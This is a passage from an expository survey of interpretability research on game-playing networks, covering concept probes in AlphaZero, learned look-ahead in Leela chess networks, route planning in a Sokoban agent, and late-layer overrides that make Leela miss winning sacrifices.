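All four networks had the same rules, objective and training method, but two strongly preferred the Berlin and two strongly preferred the pawn move. The first run favored the pawn move, which contradicts two conclusions an observer might draw from seeing only the second run: that the pawn move is bad, or that AlphaZero favors the solid positions the Berlin leads to.

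These percentages forecast search visits, so they don't measure how much better one move is than the other. Training may also exaggerate a small early preference, because a move with a higher prior gets more visits, and the network is then trained to match those visits. When the two moves are equally good, game results do little to correct this. It would help to know how the value heads scored each reply. If the scores were nearly equal, the networks would evaluate the position alike and differ only in their move priors.

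The preferences also formed quickly. At the start of training, four popular replies to White's opening pawn move to e4 had a combined probability of 20%, as expected for four of 20 possible moves. Between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, their share rose to 80%. Many of the concepts emerged at roughly the same time, though the timing alone doesn't show that they caused the change.

AlphaZero's openings also developed differently from those of human players. Its choices for White's first move narrowed from an even spread over all 20 possible moves to the equivalent of an even choice among about seven. Recorded human play broadened, from the equivalent of little more than one move before 1800 to between three and four by the end of the twentieth century. The human figures reflect the collective knowledge of many players, while AlphaZero's come from a single player that started as a beginner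 and whose training games included deliberate randomness.

### What a probe leaves open

McGrath and colleagues state that their probes measure correlation. A probe may detect something that usually accompanies a concept rather than the concept itself. Testing on new positions doesn't rule this out if the two also occur together in those positions.

Chess concepts are hard to change one at a time, which makes it difficult to test the network by changing a concept and observing the effect. Suppose a queen stands between its king and an enemy rook that could capture the queen. Moving the queen out of the way removes that threat but puts the king in check. An experimenter could instead alter the network's internal activity, but this might produce a pattern of activity that never occurs in real play, and the network's response might then mean very little.

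The result also depends on the choice of probe. A more powerful probe might find concepts that a linear one misses, but it might also compute a concept itself, making it seem that the network encodes it. Sparse probes can miss concepts tied to particular squares. If the network marks the square of any queen that can be captured, a sparse probe may use only the squares where this happens most often and miss the rest, even though the network has marked every one correctly.

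Some concepts also contain a judgement. Stockfish's threats term combines which threats exist with how much each one matters. A low score could mean that the network doesn't detect the threats, or that it detects them all but weighs them differently. The narrower concept of whether a player can capture the queen scored well, so different weighting explains at least part of the low score for threats.

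Probes can only detect concepts that researchers choose to test for. McGrath and colleagues therefore broke each layer's activity into 36 recurring patterns without using any chess concepts. One pattern in layer 3 seemed to count how many enemy pieces could move to each square. Most patterns in the later layers remained unexplained. Much of what happens between recognising a position and choosing a move may therefore lie outside the list of human concepts they tested.

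### Testing whether AlphaZero uses a concept

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) used both probes and tests of play to study a version of AlphaZero trained on Hex. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells on a board, and each tries to build a chain between two opposite edges. One basic concept is the bridge, a pair of pieces that can be joined through either of two empty cells. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other, so the pieces are as good as connected.

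For each of nine concepts, Lovering and colleagues trained probes on about 2,000 boards and tested them on 500 more. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which kept the information but destroyed the patterns. The difference in accuracy between the original and rearranged boards measures how much a probe gains from patterns that matter in Hex. They also tested play on 100 boards per concept. To test the bridge, they had the opponent fill one of its two empty cells on a board where AlphaZero would lose unless it filled the other.

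By the end of its training in the board game Hex, AlphaZero could use all seven of the concepts that help a player connect. It did worse with the two that help a player avoid useless moves, such as filling a dead cell, which can't affect the result whoever fills it. AlphaZero made useless moves of this kind in 25% of the tests.

This could be a failure to recognise dead cells, and the probes had more difficulty detecting these two concepts. But AlphaZero also had no reason to avoid dead cells, because its training rewarded a win equally however long it took. In one position that was already won, it valued most moves above 0.98 and took longer than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. An early version of Samuel's checkers program had the same problem. Because a wasted move can reflect the objective rather than a gap in knowledge, Lovering and colleagues used positions where only the right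 reply would win. When they removed the opponent's threat to win, AlphaZero passed fewer tests because it often chose a slower win.

Moves chosen by search began to pass the tests before moves chosen by the policy head alone, and performance on the tests improved before results on the probes did. From this timing, Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search finds a concept first and the network then learns it by training to match the search. This fits the way AlphaZero trains, although the order depends partly on how they define a first improvement, which is a rise of 5% above the starting level.

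These tests are better evidence than a probe alone that AlphaZero uses a concept, but they don't connect its behavior to the probe's results. Lovering and colleagues did not check whether AlphaZero mishandles a bridge on the same boards where the probe fails to detect one. AlphaZero might also pass several of the tests with one general skill, blocking a chain that is about to win.

Hammersborg and Strümke tried to guarantee which information a network uses. They trained a copy of a Leela-style network together with a second network that hides parts of the board, so that the copy never receives the hidden pieces as input. In a mate-in-one puzzle, the second network gave surprisingly low importance to the king about to be mated. The king's importance rose when they moved it to a less usual square. They think the copy could infer the king's position from the pieces around it. So even with a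 guarantee about the input, a hidden piece may still affect the choice of move. The method also explains only the retrained copy, which may not work in the same way as the original.

### Concepts in unfamiliar positions

If a network has learned the concept of controlling the centre, a probe for that concept should still work when the pieces start in unusual places. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) tested this on the 270-million-parameter network that Ruoss and colleagues trained to imitate Stockfish's evaluations. They used Chess960, which shuffles the back-row pieces so that memorised openings are no use. Experts labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each of six strategic concepts, for comparison with an existing set from standard chess.

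The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the best of their three types of probe.

| Concept | Trained and tested on standard chess | Trained on standard chess, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b or c pawns | 83.3 | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| Advancing the f, g or h pawns | 84.6 | 75.8 | 68.7 |
| Control of the centre | 77.2 | 72.9 | 74.6 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 | 72.5 |
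| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 | 65.6 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7 | 74.6 | 76.5 |

Probe accuracy fell by 1.5 to 12 percentage points on Chess960 for all three types of probe, less than the "10-20%" in the study's abstract. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of understanding the concepts. The network also plays much worse at Chess960, which supports this conclusion. But the accuracy drop in the table could come from the probes. A probe trained on standard positions may have learned to detect arrangements that usually accompany a knight outpost, and those arrangements would be missing from Chess960 even if the network recognised the outpost itself.

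Lomasov and colleagues also found that concepts became harder to detect deeper in the network. One type of probe was 70–85% accurate in layers 2 to 5, but only 50–65% accurate by layer 15 of 18 (guessing would score 50% on an evenly divided set). They describe the later layers as increasingly alien, but earlier studies suggest a less dramatic explanation. All six of the Chess960 concepts are strategic, so a network might use them early and then concentrate on particular moves. AlphaZero's later layers also lost the imbalance term, and in Hex, long-term concepts were easiest to detect in the middle layers, while those that could win at once were easiest to detect near the end.

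The small amount of data makes the figures harder to interpret. The standard set contained 1,500 positions, whereas a typical AlphaZero probe used 100,000. Probes trained only on Chess960 had fewer than 200 positions, which may be why several did worse than probes trained on standard chess. The probe with access to the most activity in each layer was the least accurate. It had all the information available to the others, so its low scores were probably due to a lack of training examples.

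### Changing a concept inside the network

Another approach is to find patterns in the network's activity first and then ask what they mean. *Chessformer* reports that the newest Leela design contains features corresponding to forks and pins, and others that match less familiar patterns. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* splits a Leela network's activity into features, proposes what some of them represent, and tests each proposal with a chess rule. One feature was active only on the opponent's knights. Another seemed to mark squares where the enemy queen threatened mate. The rule for it held in 67% of the cases where the feature was active, but the feature was active in only 10% of the cases the rule covered, so the description is rough at best.

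They also changed a feature to see whether the network used it. In one position, White could mate by taking the h7 pawn with the queen. Black had a rook on the same row, but a knight stood between it and the pawn. A feature that marks squares defended by an enemy rook was active on the knight's square and inactive on h7. When they copied its activity to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn, the probability of the mating move fell from 28.75% to 9.32%. Several features related to queen attacks on h7 also switched off. This is consistent with the network using the feature to judge whether the capture is safe, though it is a case study of a single position.

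## Evidence that chess and puzzle networks look ahead internally

A feature that marks the squares a rook defends describes the current position. Planning a mate also requires information about future positions, because the piece that gives mate may not have reached its square yet. If a network also computes where pieces could be a few moves later, some of what looks like intuition from the outside is look-ahead, and someone examining the network might be able to recover a plan from that computation.

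Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) began the research on look-ahead in chess networks with *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They studied Leela's T82 network, which has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, without its tree search. They define look-ahead as representing particular future moves and using them to choose the current one.

T82 keeps a separate list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores for a single square, such as h4. At the end, it scores each move using only the lists for the squares where the piece starts and lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store each future move in the lists for that move's two squares.

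### A knight sacrifice

In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White gives check by moving a knight to g6. Black has to take it with a pawn, which opens a line to the king, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. The researchers count each player's turn as a move, so the knight moves first, the pawn second and the rook third. The first move loses a knight and makes sense only because of the third.

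"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with a single winning move. A network can solve many of these by recognising a familiar pattern, so the study used a much smaller network, with 390,000 parameters, as a filter. It kept a puzzle only if the small network gave each of the player's moves in the winning line a probability of 10% or less and Leela gave each at least 50%. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply a fairly high probability, so that there was one clear line to look for. About 22,500 puzzles passed. The results therefore cover only hard tactical positions that Leela gets right, and leave out cases where it finds the winning move but plays another.

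### Activation patching, step by step

To find out which parts of the network mattered, Jenner and colleagues used activation patching:

1. Make a small change to the board, such as adding a pawn, so that the right move no longer works.
2. Run the network on the altered board and record its internal activity.
3. Run it on the original board, but at one square in one layer, replace the activity with the activity recorded from the altered board.
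4. Let the remaining layers run as usual and see how far the probability of the right move falls.
5. Repeat this for every square and layer.

A large fall means the network depended on the information stored there. The change must be chosen carefully, because a drastic one would alter the activity almost everywhere. Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred small changes for each puzzle and looked for one that ruined the right move in Leela's evaluation but made little difference to the small network. In the knight puzzle, the change was on h6, where a piece would block the rook's check from h4.

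They measured the effect in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the right move. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most important of the other 61 squares in each puzzle, which exclude the altered square and the square where the first move lands, reduced the log odds by only 0.55, enough to lower 50% to about 37%.

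In the knight puzzle, the most important square was h6 in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late layers. The importance of h6 and g6 is unsurprising, since the two boards differ at h6 and the network uses g6 to score the knight move. Neither reason applies to h4, which probably matters because the network has stored information there about the rook's future move.

The opponent's reply didn't have a similar effect, even in puzzles where it landed on a different square from the first move. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may have been too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the player's first move look any worse.

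### How the third move affects the first

Information about h4 has to reach g6 before it can affect the score of the knight move. In a transformer, attention heads copy information between squares. T82 has 360 of them, and each uses a table of 4,096 weights that set how much information each square takes from every other.

When Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one at a time, the twelfth head in layer 12 (L12H12) stood out. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest attention weight carried information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting this single weight to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. The result is remarkably precise, since the network has about 1.5 million such weights. But removing the single weight had a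 smaller effect in most puzzles, so L12H12 is probably not the only route for this information.

Other heads follow the way pieces move. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 that link squares a knight's move apart, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In puzzles with more than three moves, they then blocked the heads for the piece making the third move from taking information from the square where it would land. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces or blocking a random square had little effect. The network therefore seems to compute what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached.

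The researchers also trained a probe to predict the third move's square from the network's activity, given the first move's square. Using activity after layer 12, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. The test used only forcing puzzles that Leela had already solved, and the probe would presumably do worse in a quiet position with several reasonable plans.

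In the final version of the study, Jenner and colleagues repeated the patching experiments on the value head and found similar effects. The third move therefore influences the network's estimate of White's chance of winning as well as its choice of move.

### One line or several

These experiments follow a single line of play, so they don't show that Leela compares alternatives, as it would have to for its look-ahead to count as search. In Filan's interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner described two procedures that would fit the results. The network might start from a promising checkmate and look for a move that prepares it, or it might take each possible first move and work out what could follow.

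Jenner also described an unpublished test on a few positions with two ways to start a mating attack. The network still evaluated the position as winning when the team interfered with one of them, but its evaluation dropped sharply when they interfered with both. This is what one would expect if the network had found both attacks and needed only one, but the team never turned the test into a proper experiment.

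Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested longer lines and alternatives on the same network and found effects from as far ahead as the seventh move (the player's fourth, counting both sides' moves). The seventh seems close to the limit, since patching its square had only a small effect and a probe for it did only slightly better than the same probe on a random network.

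L12H12 also carried information back from the fifth move and, in some puzzles, the seventh. It responded to similar patterns of moves whether they came at the start of a line or later, which suggests that the network reuses one mechanism at different distances. But L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to, as in the knight sacrifice, and when the line ends in mate. In some longer lines without a mate, a different head contributes more. Jenner and colleagues had also found weaker effects without such a capture. Their filter selected for these captures, which occurred in 83% of the filtered puzzles but only 47% of the original ones.

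To test whether Leela looks ahead along alternative lines of play, Cruz searched more than four million puzzles for positions in which Leela gave two first moves a probability of at least 30% each and both had a clear continuation. Only about 600 qualified. Patching the third move's square in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line.

Part of this is automatic, because the probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering one move's probability raises the total for the rest. But the result also means that the score of each first move depends on a later move in its own line. This is close to comparing two plans, at least in positions selected for having two. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't show whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

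### The case for pattern recognition

In the LessWrong post *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, p.b. (2024) argued that all the evidence from Jenner and colleagues fits a network that has memorised patterns several moves long. A pattern for the knight sacrifice would have to include that a rook can get to h4, so activity on h4 would matter even if the network never worked through the moves. The difference should show up in unfamiliar positions, where a general procedure would still work but a memorised pattern might not.

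To test this, p.b. collected problems by chess composers, which tend not to look like positions from real games and are designed to be hard to guess. After checking them with Stockfish, p.b. kept 1,895 in which White had only one winning move. Leela's policy head chose that move in just over half of them.

Leela solved longer mates more often than shorter ones, although longer ones should have been harder if it had found them by looking ahead. Its average predicted chance of winning was about 40% for the mates it solved, regardless of their length, and about 30% for those it missed. If it had found a mate, the prediction should have been close to 100%. When White was far enough behind in material, the prediction fell to around zero, even in problems where Leela chose the winning move.

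Material is irrelevant once a program has found a forced mate, so these results are good evidence that Leela usually chose the right move without finding the mate. Jenner replied in the comments that the problems were probably so hard that Leela often got the first move right by luck, because the move looked natural. The original study had tried to exclude such cases by discarding puzzles that the small network could solve. Jenner also thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength.

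Jenner disagreed with the post less than the titles of the two works suggest. The post concludes that deliberate calculation can't be a substantial part of Leela's skill, but allows that the network might occasionally look ahead. Jenner thought the problems were too unusual to support so strong a conclusion, but expected most of Leela's parameters to store knowledge and patterns.

According to p.b., a network that had learned a real search algorithm would no longer need much of its stored knowledge, and Leela shows no sign of having reached that point. Jenner thought that a program can lie anywhere between a table of memorised answers and a brute-force search, with no such turning point, and that Leela is far from both ends.

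One experiment p.b. proposed was to retrain Leela on helpmates, problems in which the two sides cooperate to checkmate one king. A general look-ahead procedure should transfer to the new task better than a large stock of patterns for winning games. Jenner expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than a new network would, but mostly because of its pattern recognition, so fast learning wouldn't settle whether Leela uses a general look-ahead procedure.

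### Plans in Sokoban

The evidence is clearer in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that has no tree search and no built-in model of the game. Its network has three layers that keep a memory from move to move and run three times before each move.

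Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and acts on them. To look for plans, they trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". The probes were far more accurate when given the network's activity than when given the board alone.

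The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow from both ends and change as the agent runs. In one level, the arrows first followed a plausible but unworkable route, then switched to a longer, workable one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the arrows predicted its later moves more accurately.

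Bush and colleagues then tried to change the agent's plans in levels with a short route, which it normally took, and a long one. They steered the network by adding the probe's direction for "never" on squares along the short route and its direction for the first step of the long route. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random directions of similar size.

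| Route they tried to change | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

This is stronger evidence than a drop in performance, because the agent carried out a different plan and still solved the level. Jenner told Filan that the team had no comparable result for Leela. They could make it miss its best move, but hadn't used a probe to make it choose a specific different move.

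### How the Sokoban network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the procedure in an agent of the same design. They found that they could read its plans without probes. The network has 96 channels, each a grid that matches the board, and 59 of them hold parts of planned routes. One channel, for instance, is active on squares from which a box will later move right. The network builds a route roughly as follows:

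1. Channels become active next to the boxes and the targets.
2. The network's weights extend each route a square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. The weights for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a route tends to turn only when something is in the way.
3. Walls produce negative values. The same weights pass these back along the route and erase its last few squares, which lets another route grow.
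4. If a box could go in two directions from the same square, each direction suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested these steps by interfering with them. When they repeatedly erased what the 59 route channels had stored from earlier steps, the agent's success rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. In a level where the network had to abandon a dead end, they made the negative values at a wall positive, and the planned route went through the wall. In another level, with two equally good routes, they removed the connections through which the two directions suppress each other, and both routes stayed active.

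This counts as search because the network develops alternatives and chooses between them while deciding what to do. Unlike AlphaZero, which builds a tree of positions, the network compares pieces of routes on a single map. An observer can still follow the search by watching the routes grow.

Knowing about the plan also helps explain behaviour that would otherwise look pointless. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that the agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level. This gives the network more time to compute, and its plans improve over those first few steps.

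Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving it by one square sometimes changes its plan for no good reason. They found similar channels and connections in four other training runs, which suggests that the procedure isn't unique to one network. But all five networks had the same design, with channels laid out like the board. A different type of network might store its plans in a form that is much harder to read.

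### Whether the plan reveals the goal

During training, the Sokoban agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and lost 0.1 for every step. It usually takes short routes because the network extends every route at about the same speed, so the shortest is the first to connect a box to a target. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that activity in the route channels reflects a plan's length, though an observer might conclude from the short routes that the network gives longer plans a lower score.

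In one test, the network started with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing two squares. It chose the longer route, although the six extra pushes lowered the score by 0.6 points. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two, it chose the short one. The agent's apparent preference for short routes therefore depends on which route the network completes first.

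Taufeeque and colleagues compare the route channels to a value function, because targets produce positive activity, obstacles produce negative activity, and the network selects the stronger route. They conclude that the agent is a mesa-optimizer, which *Risks from Learned Optimization* defines as a trained model that is itself an optimizer. The evidence is strong for an internal search but much weaker for an explicit objective. The preference for one route over another is spread across the weights that start routes, extend them and make them compete. Taufeeque and colleagues didn't identify a separate representation of the objective that they could change to make the agent pursue something else.

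Researchers know even less about why Leela prefers one outcome to another. It could have learned to look for checkmates by imitating a search, without representing winning as a goal. Someone who recovered the whole line from the network's activity, from the knight on g6 to the rook on h4, would know the plan but would still need the rules of chess to explain why it justified sacrificing a knight.

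## When the network finds the winning move and plays another

Jenner and colleagues studied puzzles that Leela solves, so their results leave open whether the network can look ahead successfully and still choose the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tracked move choice layer by layer through the same network, T82. Their 2026 revision, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, reports thousands of puzzles in which a middle layer ranks the winning move first but the final output ranks another move above it.

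### Reading a move from every layer

T82 normally produces move probabilities only after its last layer. To get them earlier, the researchers adapted the logit lens, a method from language model research. They switched off what the later layers would add, kept the steps that rescale the numbers between layers, and passed the result to the usual policy head. Their version requires no training, unlike some others, which train a translator to reproduce the network's final output and so would tend to hide any disagreement between the middle layers and the last.

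The policy head was trained to read the last layer, so its readings of earlier layers could have been meaningless. To check, the researchers used the readings from layers 0 to 14 as chess players and matched them against one another for 400 games per pair.

| Moves read after | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input only | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
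| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2,268 |

Playing strength rises with depth, but the last three layers account for 1,151 of the 1,917 points. They also reorder the moves, so they do more than add confidence to an early favourite. Until about layer 12, each layer's ranking has little in common with the final one, and the network is about as uncertain in the middle layers as at the end.

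In the knight sacrifice from Jenner and colleagues' study, for example, a rook move that attacks the black queen was the most probable move at layer 4, at 69.4%. The knight move became the most probable at layer 9 with only 14.7%, rose to 53.1% at layer 12, dropped to 33.2% at layer 13 and finished at 70.7%.

### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the right first move is the top choice at some earlier layer but not in the final output. In one example, Black can force mate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen. The capture has a probability of 88.3% at layer 12, 30.6% at layer 13 and 5.8% in the final output. The network retreats the queen to c8 instead, which leaves Black almost five pawns behind according to Stockfish.

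To collect such cases, the researchers filtered Lichess puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had. A puzzle counted as forgotten only if Leela gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played, so Leela can follow the winning line after someone else starts it. The filter left 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that Leela solves, so forgetting is common in hard tactical positions.

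In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice. The right first move is a check in 76.9% and a capture in 77.9%, but the network plays a quiet move in 68.3%. Of the winning lines, 45.6% end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

Leela's value head, like the middle layers, seems to favor the right move. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it gives a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move the network plays. But this compares positions one move later, when less remains to be worked out. In the puzzle position itself, the value head doesn't detect the win. Its average forecast there is a 21.6% chance of winning, 42.1% of drawing and 36.3% of losing. The chance of winning rises to 75.6% only after the right move. In the puzzle with the mate on f1, it rises from 1.4% to 99.8%.

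The value head's low forecast of 21.6% fits the network's own play. The average of the value head's chances of winning after each legal move, weighted by the probability that the policy head gives each move, is 23.0%. The value head is forecasting games in which Leela will probably miss the win.

### Whether the middle layers had calculated anything

A middle layer could also rank the right move first by luck. Early layers rank captures highly, most of these solutions begin with a capture, and a puzzle counts as forgotten if even one layer ranks the right move first. The capture on f1 already ranked first at layer 0, well before the layers where Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead.

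Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the square where the third move lands again had an outsized effect, though somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles. Removing the attention weight in head L12H12 that Jenner and colleagues had singled out also had an outsized effect. In the mate on f1, this cut the capture's remaining probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. A probe could identify the third move in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones.

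These results show that look-ahead is present, but not that it caused the right move to be ranked first. A stricter test used 2,068 puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the right move was still ranked first at layer 13. Removing the L12H12 weight displaced the move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 5.8% for removing the head's largest other weight. When the researchers also removed the corresponding weight in a second head, the figure rose to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for the same kind of control. The middle layers' top move therefore depends on look-ahead in a large share of these puzzles. In the others, the information may travel by another route, or the layer may rank the move first for a simpler reason.

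The right move often ranks first until very late in the network. Each layer first moves information between squares, then processes each square separately. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranks first after the last layer moves information between squares, but no longer does after that layer processes each square.

### A shift towards caution

Since the network tends to replace sacrifices with quiet moves, the researchers suspected a general preference for safe play. To measure it, they used Stockfish 8's hand-written terms. A layer's preference for a concept is the average change in that concept over all legal moves, weighted by the layer's move probabilities:

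preference = Σ p<sub>m</sub> × (c<sub>after m</sub> − c<sub>before</sub>)

Suppose one move raises king safety by 10 and another lowers it by 20. A layer that gives them probabilities of 70% and 30% has a preference of 7 − 6 = 1, and a layer that gives them 90% and 10% has a preference of 9 − 2 = 7.

In 10,000 positions from games between engines, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. The late layers put less weight on both and more on protecting the network's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

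To test whether this shift causes the forgetting, Sandmann and colleagues steered the network against it. They calculated which change in a layer's activity would most affect the final preference for a concept, averaged it over positions from ordinary play, and added it to all 64 squares. Steering at layer 13 to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats worked best. It raised the share solved of the 10,000 puzzles that Ruoss and colleagues had used from 88.6% to 92.4%. They chose the steering strength on one half of the puzzles and tested it on the other. Steering in random directions helped much less.

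With steering at a single fixed strength, the network solved 519 additional puzzles and failed 129 that it had solved before. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles in the large filtered set, which was not used to choose that setting.

Steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so it must partly make the network play more boldly in general, and bold moves tend to be right in puzzles. The recovery rate alone therefore doesn't prove that steering uncovers a suppressed answer. Steering at layer 2 provides better evidence, and it raised the solve rate almost as much. In the 240 forgotten puzzles it recovered, the middle layers behaved much as before, and about three quarters of the improvement appeared in the last layer, as expected if steering weakens a late override.

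Another possibility is that "less concern about threats" simply means "more captures and checks", since 98.3% of the solutions start with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. Concepts that distinguish these kinds of move did tend to steer better, but the correlation was only moderate (0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles). Three of the four safety concepts steered better than this correlation predicted. The fourth, the safety of the player's own king, helped only in the last few layers.

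"Safety" is therefore a reasonable but rough label for the preference. The old formulas for king safety and threats describe even Stockfish's own network poorly, and here they score a position only one move ahead. Sandmann and colleagues can't say how the network implements the preference. They found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, but ran the steering and look-ahead tests only on T82. They tested steering on puzzles, where the winning move is unusually likely to be a sacrifice, so steering Leela toward bolder play might well make it lose more games.

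### Late layers in a network that imitates people

Research on Maia-3, a network from *Chessformer* that predicts human moves, gives a different view of late layers. Maia-3 takes a player's rating as an input, so researchers can get predictions for weak or strong players without changing any weights. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) removed each of Maia-3's 128 attention heads in turn, measured how much a move's score changed, and calculated the heads' average layer, weighting each head by its effect.

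As the rating input rose from 700 to 2500, this average moved 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks and just over half a layer deeper for forks by other pieces, in a network with eight layers. It also moved deeper for quiet moves, and for blunders that became less likely as the rating rose. Deeper layers therefore matter more at higher skill, both for raising a move's probability and for lowering it. In sacrifice puzzles, the average shifted no further for the winning moves than for the best alternatives in the same positions.

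So Maia-3's deeper attention heads show no sign of specialising in sacrifices. That doesn't contradict the Leela result, because Litman tested only attention heads, and much of Leela's override happens in the step after attention. Late layers can also oppose quiet moves. Litman's *Fork around and find out part 3* (2026) describes a head in layer 5 of a small Maia-3 network that at first seemed to detect knight forks. It turned out mainly to lower the scores of pointless, quiet knight moves.

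### What the training asked for

Leela's policy head learns to match the visit counts of a tree search, so its tendency to avoid these sacrifices could have come from the training target. If the search rarely visited them, training would have rewarded the network for giving them low probability.

Sandmann and colleagues ran the search from Leela's training on every forgotten puzzle, with the original settings. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the right move, and the right move had the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. The training target would therefore have favored the solution if these positions had come up in training, but they probably never did.

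The policy loss shows how training could still produce the override. On forgotten puzzles, the average loss is 1.72 for the moves read at layer 13 and 2.22 for the final output, so the last layer worsens the match with the search by about 0.5. On solved puzzles, it improves the match by about as much, lowering the loss from 1.03 to 0.52. If training positions were a mixture of these two kinds, the last layer would lower the average loss whenever more than about half were of the solved kind. The contrast is partly built in, since the researchers sorted the puzzles by whether the final output was right, but it shows how the override could lower the loss on average while raising it in a recognisable group of positions.

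Nobody wrote a preference for safe play into Leela, and in these positions the training target runs against it. It is less clear whether the preference counts as something Leela values. In most positions, a search soon abandons a move that gives away the queen, so a network that predicts few visits for such moves is usually right. Its caution could therefore be a mistaken prediction about sacrifices rather than a preference for safety over winning.

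Testing the full engine helps separate these explanations. If Leela valued safety for its own sake, it could still reject the sacrifice after a longer search that covered the whole line. The table shows how often the engine played the right first move in forgotten puzzles, by the number of positions it could search and the layer that supplied the move probabilities.

| Positions searched | Probabilities from final layer | Probabilities from layer 13 |
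|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The caution almost disappears as the search grows, which suggests that it lies mainly in the network's forecast of which moves are worth searching. But it still makes small searches less effective. With the final layer's probabilities, the engine has to search about 32 positions to do slightly better than it does with layer 13's probabilities and 8 positions.

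An observer who saw only the network's own moves could reasonably conclude that it values safety above winning, and would then mispredict the full engine's moves. The search can correct the low priors because the value head usually scores the position after the sacrifice as a win. In 49 of the 8,648 puzzles, the training search did not rank the winning move first. In most of those, the value head scored the position after the sacrifice as a loss, so the search gave it few visits.

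## Extracting AlphaZero's own concepts and teaching them to grandmasters

A program that taught itself chess may use ideas that human players don't have, as well as familiar ones such as sacrifices and king safety. Probes are a poor way to find the unfamiliar ideas because someone has to decide what to probe for, as McGrath and colleagues did with known human concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead used the search's choices between lines of play to find concepts in AlphaZero's network. They then tested whether four of the world's best players could learn these concepts.

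### Using the search to find a concept

The team represents a concept as a direction in the network's activity, defined by a list of weights like a probe's. To find the direction, they need only pairs of lines, one that the search chose and one that it rejected, whereas training a probe for king safety requires positions that already have king safety scores.

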